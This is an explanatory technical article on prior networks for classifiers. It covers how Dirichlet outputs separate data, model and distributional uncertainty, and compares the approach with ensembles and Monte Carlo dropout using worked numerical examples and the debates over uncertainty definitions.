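# Prior networks: separating data uncertainty from distributional uncertainty in a classifier's predictions

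## What a classifier's probabilities leave out

An ordinary neural network classifier outputs one list of probabilities, such as 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% fox. A prior network is a neural network classifier that outputs a distribution over all such lists, which is narrow when the input resembles the training data and wide when it does not. Malinin and Gales, at the University of Cambridge, introduced the design in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) for uses where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as driving and medicine. An ordinary classifier's probabilities don't show whether a prediction is uncertain because the input is familiar but ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data, and they wanted to separate the two.

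### Logits, softmax and entropy

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For an image of a handwritten digit, the last layer of the network computes ten numbers, one per class. These raw scores, the logits, can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

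Here $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the probability of that class. The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and together they form the class-probability vector $\pi$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so any information in their overall level is lost.

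Training adjusts the network's parameters to give the correct label a high probability on each training image. It doesn't specify what probabilities the network should give for other kinds of images.

A common way to condense a class-probability vector into one number is its entropy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_c \pi_c \ln \pi_c$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The vector above has an entropy of 0.83 nats, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes and 2.30 for ten. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, also gives a cruder alternative that is easier to compute: one minus the largest probability.

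Each vector of class probabilities corresponds to a point in a shape called a simplex. For a classifier that knows only the digits 1, 4 and 7, the simplex is a triangle. The corners stand for certainty in one digit, the centre for a probability of one third for each digit, and the midpoint of the side between the 1 and 7 corners for the vector (0.5, 0, 0.5). With ten classes the simplex has ten corners and too many dimensions to draw, but the geometry works the same way.

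### A smudge and a foreign letter

Suppose a classifier reads the digits of postcodes on envelopes. One envelope has a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Another has the Hebrew letter vav, a vertical stroke with a short hook at the top, and the training data contained no Hebrew. The classifier may well give 1 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each in both cases. The two predictions are then the same point on the simplex, with the same entropy of 0.69 nats, so no calculation on the probabilities alone can distinguish the smudged digit from the unfamiliar letter.

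The two inputs call for different responses, though. For the smudge, the probabilities are reasonable because the figure is either a 1 or a 7, and a clerk can settle which by checking the name of the town. More training images would not remove the smudge. For the vav, both candidates are wrong. The machine should reject the reading, and if Hebrew addresses will keep arriving, somebody should collect labelled examples of them and retrain the network. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) draws a similar distinction in reading emotions from faces. Its system defers ambiguous faces and rejects unfamiliar inputs. A threshold on one score cannot separate these two groups, because both lie on the same side of it.

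An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The smudged digit is in-distribution, because real post contains smudges and the training set presumably did too. The vav is OOD. Malinin and Gales call doubt about the smudged digit data uncertainty and doubt about the vav distributional uncertainty.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built something close to this example. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and added generated digits that have more than one plausible label. They trained networks on the mixture, then tested them on these digits and on small pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it was arbitrary, and networks trained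 on the same data could give the same picture low, middling or high entropy.

Classifiers often give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, so the even split for the vav was lucky. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested a digit classifier trained on MNIST on inputs that were not digits. The probability of the top class averaged 86% on handwritten characters from many alphabets (the Omniglot dataset), 92% on letters in printed typefaces and 91% on random noise. An even split over the ten digits would have given 10%.

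Classifiers can give confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data, partly for a mathematical reason. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, and a network of such units is piecewise linear. As an input moves far enough from the training data in a fixed direction, the logits eventually change linearly, the gaps between them usually grow without limit, and the softmax drives one probability towards 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions there. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, emphasize a simpler reason. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish cats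 from dogs. If an airplane has one of those features, the classifier may label it confidently, which is not an error by the standard used in training.

### Measuring how well a score separates two groups

A misleading probability can still be a useful score, because detection only needs unfamiliar inputs to rank above familiar ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

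Suppose three foreign letters (the positives) have entropies of 1.9, 1.2 and 0.4, and two digits have entropies of 0.7 and 0.1. The first two letters have higher entropies than both digits, and the third has a higher entropy than only the second digit. The letter therefore has the higher entropy in five of the six letter-digit pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Calculating it doesn't require a cut-off. Doubling every entropy would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is no evidence that the sizes of the entropies are meaningful.

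Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier did rather well by this measure. They took a low top probability as the sign of an unfamiliar input and got an AUROC of 96% for the Omniglot characters, 90% for noise and 85% for the typeface letters. An average top probability of 86% is high for something that is not a digit, but real digits usually got a higher one.

These figures overstate how well softmax entropy detects unfamiliar inputs, because MNIST digits are mostly clean and few of them produce entropy as high as the foreign characters do. Malinin and Gales made the digits harder to read by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to pixel values that ran from −1 to 1, in both training and testing. Without the noise, an ordinary network's entropy had separated MNIST digits from Omniglot characters with an AUROC of 98.8%. With it, the AUROC fell to 58.4%, where chance is 50%. When familiar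 inputs are also hard to read, high entropy is no longer a good sign that an input is unfamiliar.

### Many networks in place of one

The traditional remedy comes from Bayesian statistics. Training returns one setting of the parameters, but many other settings would fit the same data about as well. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them. It starts with a prior distribution over the parameters $\theta$, uses Bayes' rule to reweight each setting by how well it explains the training data $D$, and predicts with the weighted average:

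$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Averaging the predictions of several plausible networks gives another vector of class probabilities, and its entropy still cannot separate data uncertainty from distributional uncertainty. The disagreement among the networks adds information. The hope is that they will agree near the training data, which constrains them all, and disagree elsewhere, where no data constrains them.

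Suppose ten such networks each output 0.5 for 1 and 0.5 for 7 when given the smudge. Given the vav, five put all their probability on 1 and the other five put all of it on 7. The average prediction is the same for both images. On the simplex, the predictions for the smudge are ten points at the middle of a side, while those for the vav are five points at each end of that side. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the first situation to several doctors who all find a case too uncertain to diagnose, and the second to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

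To put a number on the disagreement one needs a measure of mismatch between distributions, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It measures how poorly a distribution $q$ stands in for a distribution $p$, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities over the outcomes that $p$ produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are equal, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.51 nats for $p$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $q$ = (0.9, 0.1), and 0.37 nats with the two swapped. For the ten networks, we compute the divergence of each network's output from the average output. All ten divergences are zero for the smudge and 0.69 nats for the vav. The mean of the ten divergences is called the mutual information, and it equals the entropy of the average prediction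 minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Computing this exactly would mean integrating over every setting of the network's parameters. Valdenegro-Toro explains that this is computationally infeasible, since a usable network has millions of parameters. In practice, people sample a few networks, usually by one of two methods that take little computation.

The first is Monte Carlo dropout. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step, to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. Practitioners normally switch it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on and passing the same image through the network many times, each time with different units missing. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. They also derived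 a formal link between dropout training and approximate Bayesian inference. To illustrate the method, they rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the probability of the winning class could be close to 1 on a single pass, even though the outputs of a hundred passes were scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

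Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run and one stored network, and it works on existing networks that were trained with dropout. However, it needs repeated passes for every input at prediction time. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for some of their plots but found that ten could give a reasonable estimate.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of the same network on the same data and averaged their outputs. Each copy started from different random parameters and was trained on the data in a different order. The paper recommends five copies, which requires five training runs, storage for five networks and five passes per input. Mukhoti and colleagues cite this burden as an obstacle to real-life and mobile use.

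When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, the entropy of the averaged prediction grew as they added networks. It grew faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave confident answers for some letters. Mukhoti and colleagues later measured the disagreement between networks directly, using five networks on a one-dimensional toy problem. Entropy was high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, while mutual information, the measure of disagreement, was high only for unfamiliar ones, as the theory predicts.

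The theory offers no guarantee, however. In the digits-and-letters test, the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that such cases arise because neither method ever compares the input with the training data. Disagreement rises on an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond to it differently, and networks that have converged on similar solutions will make the same mistakes.

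Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles give mixed results. Malinin and Gales trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether it could pick out photographs of house numbers. The mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout reached an AUROC of 83.7%, worse than the 90.8% from the plain entropy of a single ordinary network. Ensembles are generally considered better than dropout, and usually are, but there are exceptions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an ensemble of ten networks that predicted the outcome of simulated bumper crashes understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, judging by how often the true value fell inside the predicted range. Dropout did not, and it took about a tenth as much computation to train.

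Malinin and Gales concluded that with tens of millions of parameters, it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that produce the right spread as a by-product. In 2018 they proposed that one network output the spread directly. Their prior network returns a distribution over the simplex in a single pass, and its training explicitly rewards a sharp distribution on familiar inputs and a flat one on unfamiliar inputs.

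## Data, model and distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. They attribute data uncertainty (the smudged digit) to the natural complexity of the task, such as overlapping classes or labeling errors, and regard it as irreducible. Model uncertainty is doubt about the network's parameters given the training data, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Distributional uncertainty (the vav) comes from a mismatch between the training data and the data the network receives in use.

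Each kind of uncertainty requires a different action. When distributional uncertainty is high, the 2018 paper recommends collecting training data from the new distribution. The definitions suggest that more data of the existing kind should help when model uncertainty is high, and that the system has to pass the input to a person or accept some risk of error when data uncertainty is high.

### One integral with three terms

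The Bayesian approach has no separate term for distributional uncertainty and treats an unfamiliar input as a case of model uncertainty. Malinin and Gales gave the mismatch a term of its own by adding a layer to the Bayesian average:

$$P(y=c \mid x^*, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(y=c \mid \pi)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\pi \mid x^*, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\pi\, d\theta$$

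The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the Bayesian weighting of the parameter settings $\theta$. The middle term is the network's output for a given setting and a new input $x^*$, which is a distribution over class-probability vectors $\pi$. The first term is the probability of class $c$ given one such vector, which is its entry $\pi_c$.

Suppose only two parameter settings are plausible, with equal weight, and the classifier is choosing between 1 and 7. Its inputs are the smudged digit, the Hebrew letter vav, and an old-fashioned 1 with a long upstroke, a form that appears only a few times in the training set. In the table, (1, 0) means certainty that the input is a 1, and (0, 1) means certainty that it is a 7. A real prior network should spread its output for the vav over the whole simplex, but this example uses only two points to keep the arithmetic simple.

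| Input | Output of the first setting | Output of the second setting | Average | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | All weight on (0.5, 0.5) | All weight on (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Data |
| Vav | Half on (1, 0), half on (0, 1) | Half on (1, 0), half on (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Distributional |
| Old-fashioned 1 | All weight on (1, 0) | All weight on (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Model |

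All three averages are the same. Averaging over $\pi$ first gives the ordinary Bayesian formula, in which each setting has a single vector for each input. Both settings then give (0.5, 0.5) for both the vav and the smudge, so the formula loses the difference between the two inputs that the extra layer preserves.

Each layer of uncertainty affects the next. Malinin and Gales note that uncertainty about the model's parameters makes the second-order distribution uncertain, which in turn makes the estimate of data uncertainty uncertain.

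### How the model term disappears

Averaging over every parameter setting is as infeasible for a prior network as for an ordinary one. Malinin and Gales therefore assume, for simplicity, that a single trained setting $\hat\theta$ is good enough. Formally, they replace the last term with a Dirac delta, a distribution that has all its weight on one point:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \delta(\theta - \hat\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(\pi \mid x^*, D) \approx p(\pi \mid x^*, \hat\theta)$$

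This amounts to deleting the second setting from the table. The outputs for the smudge and the vav stay the same, but the network now classifies the old-fashioned 1 as a 1 with certainty. The output doesn't show that the deleted setting fitted the training data just as well and gave the opposite answer.

A reviewer of Malinin and Gales's NeurIPS paper objected that "there is no model uncertainty in this paper" and asked why they spent time discussing it. The reviewer thought the point estimate eliminated the whole hierarchy that the paper had just introduced, but found the three terms much clearer than "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The objection is correct about the networks that Malinin and Gales trained. It doesn't refute the integral, since one could train several prior networks and average over them, but that would bring back the extra computation of an ensemble, which a single network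 was supposed to avoid.

A year later, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) replaced the three-way division with a split between data uncertainty and "knowledge uncertainty". They also called the latter "epistemic uncertainty" or "distributional uncertainty", and attributed it to a mismatch between training and test data. This split matches what a single prior network can output, but it leaves no name for uncertainty caused by having too few examples. It also changes the meaning of "epistemic", which was another name for model uncertainty in the 2018 paper and usually covers both model and distributional uncertainty in the wider literature.

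### Cases that test the boundaries

Many Europeans write a 7 with a bar through the stem. If the training data came from a country where hardly anyone does, a crossed 7 is a familiar class in a new style. By the 2018 definition, the uncertainty about it is distributional, like the uncertainty about the vav. The machine should reject the vav, but it may well classify the crossed 7 correctly, and rejecting it would then discard a correct answer. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers made the related point that what counts as out-of-distribution depends on the application. In speech recognition, it could be a foreign language, a word missing from the vocabulary or an unknown kind of background noise, and how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs varies a lot with that choice.

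The crossed 7 also exposes a problem with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. More post from the same country would not teach the classifier about crossed sevens. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point with a small artificial problem. The training data contains only type A inputs, whose labels are coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, sets the label of every type B input. Until the classifier sees a B example, the uncertainty about a B input's label is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. All of it counts as epistemic by the standard measure, mutual information, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. Yet a million more A examples would leave it at 0.69 nats, while a single B example would reduce it to zero. So epistemic uncertainty can't be both the mutual information and the part that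 vanishes with more training data.

More data of the wrong type can even slightly increase epistemic uncertainty. Young measured this in a regression example where the training inputs could not reveal the hidden fact. The epistemic uncertainty about an input outside the training range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32.

Young proposes sorting uncertainty by what would remove it: nothing, more data from the same source, or data from a different source. These categories roughly match data, model and distributional uncertainty, with the advantage of naming the action directly. They also show that the boundary between model and distributional uncertainty is gradual.

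A skin-lesion classifier might be trained on 100,000 photographs that include only five of a rare tumour. The tumour is in-distribution, so doubt about it should be model uncertainty. Young analyses a version of the artificial problem in which a small share of the training data is of type B and 10% of the B labels are wrong. The epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.37 nats. With an average of half a B example in the training set, at least a quarter of that uncertainty remains. With an average of five, Young's bounds put it between 0.01 and 0.14 nats. Five examples help a lot when the only unknown is one yes-or-no fact, but a tumour's appearance involves far more. And if the tumour appears once in 20,000 photographs, finding five more through ordinary collection would take another 100,000. It makes more sense to look for cases elsewhere, such as at a specialist clinic, which is the response suited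 to distributional uncertainty.

A prior network is poorly suited to showing this need. In Malinin and Gales's training scheme, the target for a familiar input depends on its label and a number chosen by hand, not on the number of examples in the class. Training therefore pushes the network towards a sharp distribution for the five tumour photographs as well as for the thousands of photographs of ordinary moles.

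Data uncertainty has an unclear boundary too. As Heiss and colleagues point out, measuring additional features can reduce it, and for the smudged digit the name of the town is such a feature. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, state the rule formally. If $x^1$ is the first measurement and $x^2$ a second one, then

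$$H(y \mid x^1) - H(y \mid x^1, x^2) = I(y; x^2 \mid x^1) \geq 0$$

The left side is the fall in data uncertainty, and the right side is the information the second measurement adds about the label. The inequality holds on average, so a particular input can become more ambiguous. If the town's name leaves a 90% chance that the smudge is a 1, the label's entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, and it falls to zero if the name makes the digit certain.

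Hoarau and colleagues tested the idea on insects. A classifier trained on photographs and capture locations of 20,000 insects reached 59.0% accuracy over ten classes, while one trained on the DNA of only 1,000 insects reached 84.5%. Much of the uncertainty that would have looked like noise in the photographs came from the choice of sensor. In a second test, on hospital records, the classifier found 0% of *E. coli* infections from basic patient data, 2% after adding blood tests and 40% after adding microbiological cultures. For hypertension, adding the cultures brought no improvement over the blood tests.

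A model can be too simple for its data. For example, if four clusters of points lie at the corners of a square, with class A at two opposite corners and class B at the other two, no straight line separates the classes. The best linear classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 everywhere, and ten such classifiers trained on this data all make the same predictions. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero, so the standard calculation counts all the uncertainty as data uncertainty, even though the labels contain no noise.

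Neural networks are flexible enough to separate these clusters, but Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that they can make the same kind of error. Their example is a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, with heavy noise. They trained an ensemble in which each network predicts both the height of the curve and the variance of the noise. Regularization, a set of techniques that discourage complicated fits, made the networks smooth over the oscillations. A network that predicts a mean $\hat f(x)$ where the true mean is $f(x)$ will learn a variance of about

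$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x)$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the real noise. If the prediction misses the curve by 0.6 and the real noise has a variance of 0.01, the learned variance is 0.37, nearly all of it bias. On the left side of the curve the ensemble accordingly reported too much data uncertainty. It also reported little epistemic uncertainty there, because its members were wrong in the same way. The remedy would be a different model or training procedure, which is not the action that any of the three kinds in the 2018 paper recommends.

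Ensembles also leave out the variation that would come from drawing a different training set. Their members normally share one set, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. To measure both sources of variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The ordinary ensemble understated the variation among these 200 networks. For safety-critical uses, the researchers recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty and checking separately for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge.

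### The argument that no exact split exists

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that nobody can separate the kinds exactly. They write about agents based on large language models, but their first argument concerns simple classifiers. They collect definitions from the literature and find that these contradict each other even when there is only one input and two classes. Their example is a learner that has narrowed its options to two, certainty in one class or certainty in the other. This is the position of the ten networks in the previous section that split five to five between 1 and 7 for the vav. Four definitions of epistemic uncertainty treat this case differently:

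| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Verdict on the five-to-five split |
|---|---|
| How much the plausible models disagree | As high as possible, because the predictions are opposites |
| How many models remain plausible | Close to zero, because only two candidates remain |
| How far the input is from the training data | Depends on how many similar inputs the training set contained |
| What remains after subtracting data uncertainty | Depends on the definition and estimate of data uncertainty |

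Definitions of data uncertainty also conflict. One includes all the error that the best model in a chosen family would still make with unlimited data. Another includes only the randomness of the label given the input. For the four clusters and the linear classifier, the first definition gives 0.69 nats and the second gives zero. Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, so the choice of definition also affects their estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

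Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the kinds of uncertainty interact. The estimate of data uncertainty is least reliable where epistemic uncertainty is high, because a model with little information about an input also has little information about how noisy its label is. Malinin and Gales had noted this dependence between the layers of their integral. Even for a straight-line fit, the width of a prediction interval is not the sum of a noise term and an estimation-error term. In practice, estimates of data and epistemic uncertainty are often almost perfectly correlated.

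These arguments differ in strength. Correlated estimates may only mean that the estimators are poor, an objection Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate. Not knowing the noise makes data uncertainty hard to estimate, but the true label probabilities could still be definite, just as a coin's bias is definite before anyone tosses it. The conflict between definitions is harder to dismiss, because better estimation would not resolve it. Even if two researchers knew everything about the learner, the data and the true probabilities, one could report high epistemic uncertainty and the other low because they define it differently.

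Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the conflict to researchers wanting to discuss more quantities than two terms can cover. These include the entropy of the current prediction, the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, the randomness of the process that generates the data, and the accuracy of the model. With a finite training set, for example, mutual information only estimates how much further data would reduce the entropy of a prediction, and the estimate can be far off, though mutual information is often presented as the reduction itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision and the loss that results from a wrong choice, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This definition gives the variance when the loss is the squared error of a numerical guess,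 and the entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

In the argument about language models, the type of uncertainty can also change over time. Someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The answer is ambiguous given the question, so the uncertainty looks like data uncertainty. If the chatbot can ask which country the user means, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. It becomes irreducible again once the chatbot stops asking. Kirchhof and colleagues adapted this example from an older argument about engineering in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009). Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not.

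### A distinction relative to a model and its inputs

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still considered it practical to sort uncertainties this way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the same reply for machine learning in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They write that the kind of uncertainty depends on the features that describe an input, the list of possible outputs, the family of models, and the distribution that produces the data. Changing any of these can turn one kind into another. For instance, adding a feature lowers data uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more examples.

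Scientists in other fields hold similar views. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that a richer model can find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. A post office makes that decision when it chooses a camera, ten digits and a type of network. Given those choices, the claim that more scans of this kind won't resolve the smudged digit is factual and can guide spending, even though reading the town's name would resolve it.

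The insect and hospital experiments used the distinction in this relative way. For each new case, the system of Hoarau and colleagues first checks whether it can narrow the answer to one class at a chosen error rate. If it can't, it compares the two kinds of uncertainty. It requests more labelled examples if the epistemic part is at least as large as the other, and otherwise adds a new type of measurement. With photographs and locations, only 327 of 4,000 insects passed the check, and the classifier got 89.9% of those right, compared with 59.0% overall. That improvement came from the check, so it is little evidence of whether the comparison chose the better option. The comparison also assumes that the two numbers are on the same scale, which Hoarau and colleagues call a reasonable default.

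Kirchhof and colleagues accept much of this reply. They agree that the terms remain useful, particularly for choosing which examples to label during training, and ask authors to state which definition they use and why. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "irreducible", which is defensible only with a list of the actions under consideration. Young's proof supports the same reading, since whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect.

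Distributional uncertainty fits the reply least well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold the data distribution fixed when they separate the kinds of uncertainty, whereas distributional uncertainty is doubt about whether that distribution still applies. They write that if the distribution can change without warning, even assessing uncertainty becomes difficult and perhaps impossible, and they compare this to estimating the bias of a coin that someone may swap between tosses. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* separately classes doubt about the categories and variables themselves as ontological uncertainty. The vav belongs there because no number of labelled images will help until somebody adds a class for it, whereas the crossed 7 needs only new examples of an existing class.

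A prior network does not make this distinction among unfamiliar inputs. It learns one boundary from examples that its designers sorted into familiar and unfamiliar. If they put crossed sevens in the unfamiliar set, the network learns to give them a flat distribution. It learns to give them a sharp one if the designers instead add them to the training digits with the label 7.

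## A distribution over class probabilities

A network can only output a list of numbers, so a prior network needs a family of distributions over the simplex that a short list can specify. Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet distribution, which takes one positive number per class. They mention more flexible families, but the Dirichlet has exact formulas for its mean, spread and several measures of uncertainty, so these can be computed at prediction time without sampling.

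### Concentrations and precision

For $K$ classes, the density of the Dirichlet at a class-probability vector $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \alpha_c$$

Each $\alpha_c$ is a concentration, and their sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, and the ratio in front scales the density so that the total probability is one. The product of powers determines the distribution's shape. As $\pi_c$ approaches 0, a concentration $\alpha_c$ above 1 makes the density fall to zero, and one below 1 makes it grow without limit. A concentration of exactly 1 has no effect. If every concentration is 1, the density is the same everywhere, and the distribution is called the flat Dirichlet.

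The mean and variance of each class's probability are

$$m_c = \mathrm{E}[\pi_c] = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\pi_c] = \frac{m_c(1-m_c)}{\alpha_0+1}$$

The ratios between the concentrations determine the mean, and for a given mean, the precision determines the spread. The concentrations (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1) both give a mean of one third per class, but the standard deviation of each probability is 0.05 for the first and 0.24 for the second.

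Concentrations can also be read as counts. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of this family of methods, derives this reading from Bayes' rule. Suppose somebody spins a three-coloured wheel, starting with a flat Dirichlet over the colours' probabilities. Each spin adds 1 to the concentration of the colour that comes up. After 99 spins that all land on red, the distribution has concentrations (100, 1, 1). After 33 spins on each colour, it has (34, 34, 34). A prior network instead computes the concentrations from the image, without counting anything, and what they mean depends entirely on its training.

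### From logits to concentrations

An ordinary classifier needs no new layers to output a Dirichlet. Its last layer already computes one logit per class, and exponentiating a logit gives a positive number:

$$\alpha_c = e^{z_c} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The mean of this Dirichlet is the ordinary softmax, so any softmax classifier can be read as giving the mean of a Dirichlet whose precision is unused. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to concentrations of 7.4, 2.7 and 1, with a precision of 11. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 have the same softmax but a precision of about 245,000. The standard deviation of the top class's probability is 0.14 for the first set of logits and 0.001 for the second. The spread of the Dirichlet therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards.

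Ordinary training leaves that level undetermined. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$:

$$L = -\ln \frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0} = -z_y + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the concentrations by the same factor and leaves $L$ unchanged. Cross-entropy therefore does not favor a precision of 11 over one of 245,000, so the random starting parameters and the side effects of training determine the precision. Malinin and Gales concluded that a prior network needs a different loss function.

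### The shapes a prior network should produce

Malinin and Gales want a sharp peak at a class's corner of the simplex when a familiar input clearly belongs to that class. When a familiar input is ambiguous, they want an equally sharp peak at the centre, because the network can be sure that the classes are equally likely. For the smudged digit, which could only be a 1 or a 7, the peak belongs at the midpoint of the side between those two corners. For an unfamiliar input such as the vav, they want a flat distribution, on the principle that without a reason to favour any class-probability vector, one should treat them all alike.

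In their survey, Ulmer and colleagues illustrate this with petal measurements from three species of iris. They trained a single network that outputs a Dirichlet, an ensemble of 50 networks, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet lay between the corners for those two species. For a made-up flower far from all the data, the Dirichlet was almost flat, whereas the ensemble and the dropout network still leaned towards two of the species. This is one test point in a problem with two measurements, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that the shapes are idealised, since the usual training does not encourage a network to produce them.

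The survey also includes a broad hump near one corner, for an input where one class is the most probable but the network has too little data. This hump differs from the flat shape only in how spread out it is. Nandy and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, feared that the two would be confused and proposed a different target for unfamiliar inputs, which concentrates the density along the edges of the simplex.

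### Five measures, worked for three Dirichlets

To use these shapes, a system has to reduce each one to a score. Malinin and Gales consider five, all of which have exact formulas for a Dirichlet:

$$\text{maximum probability} = \max_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$$

$$\text{total entropy} = -\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} \ln \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$$

$$\text{expected data uncertainty} = -\sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big)$$

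$$\text{mutual information} = \text{total entropy} - \text{expected data uncertainty}$$

$$\text{differential entropy} = \sum_c \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\big(\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big)$$

Maximum probability and total entropy depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet. Expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of a class-probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet. Mutual information is defined as for an ensemble, with the Dirichlet in place of the list of networks. Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet itself. It is often negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

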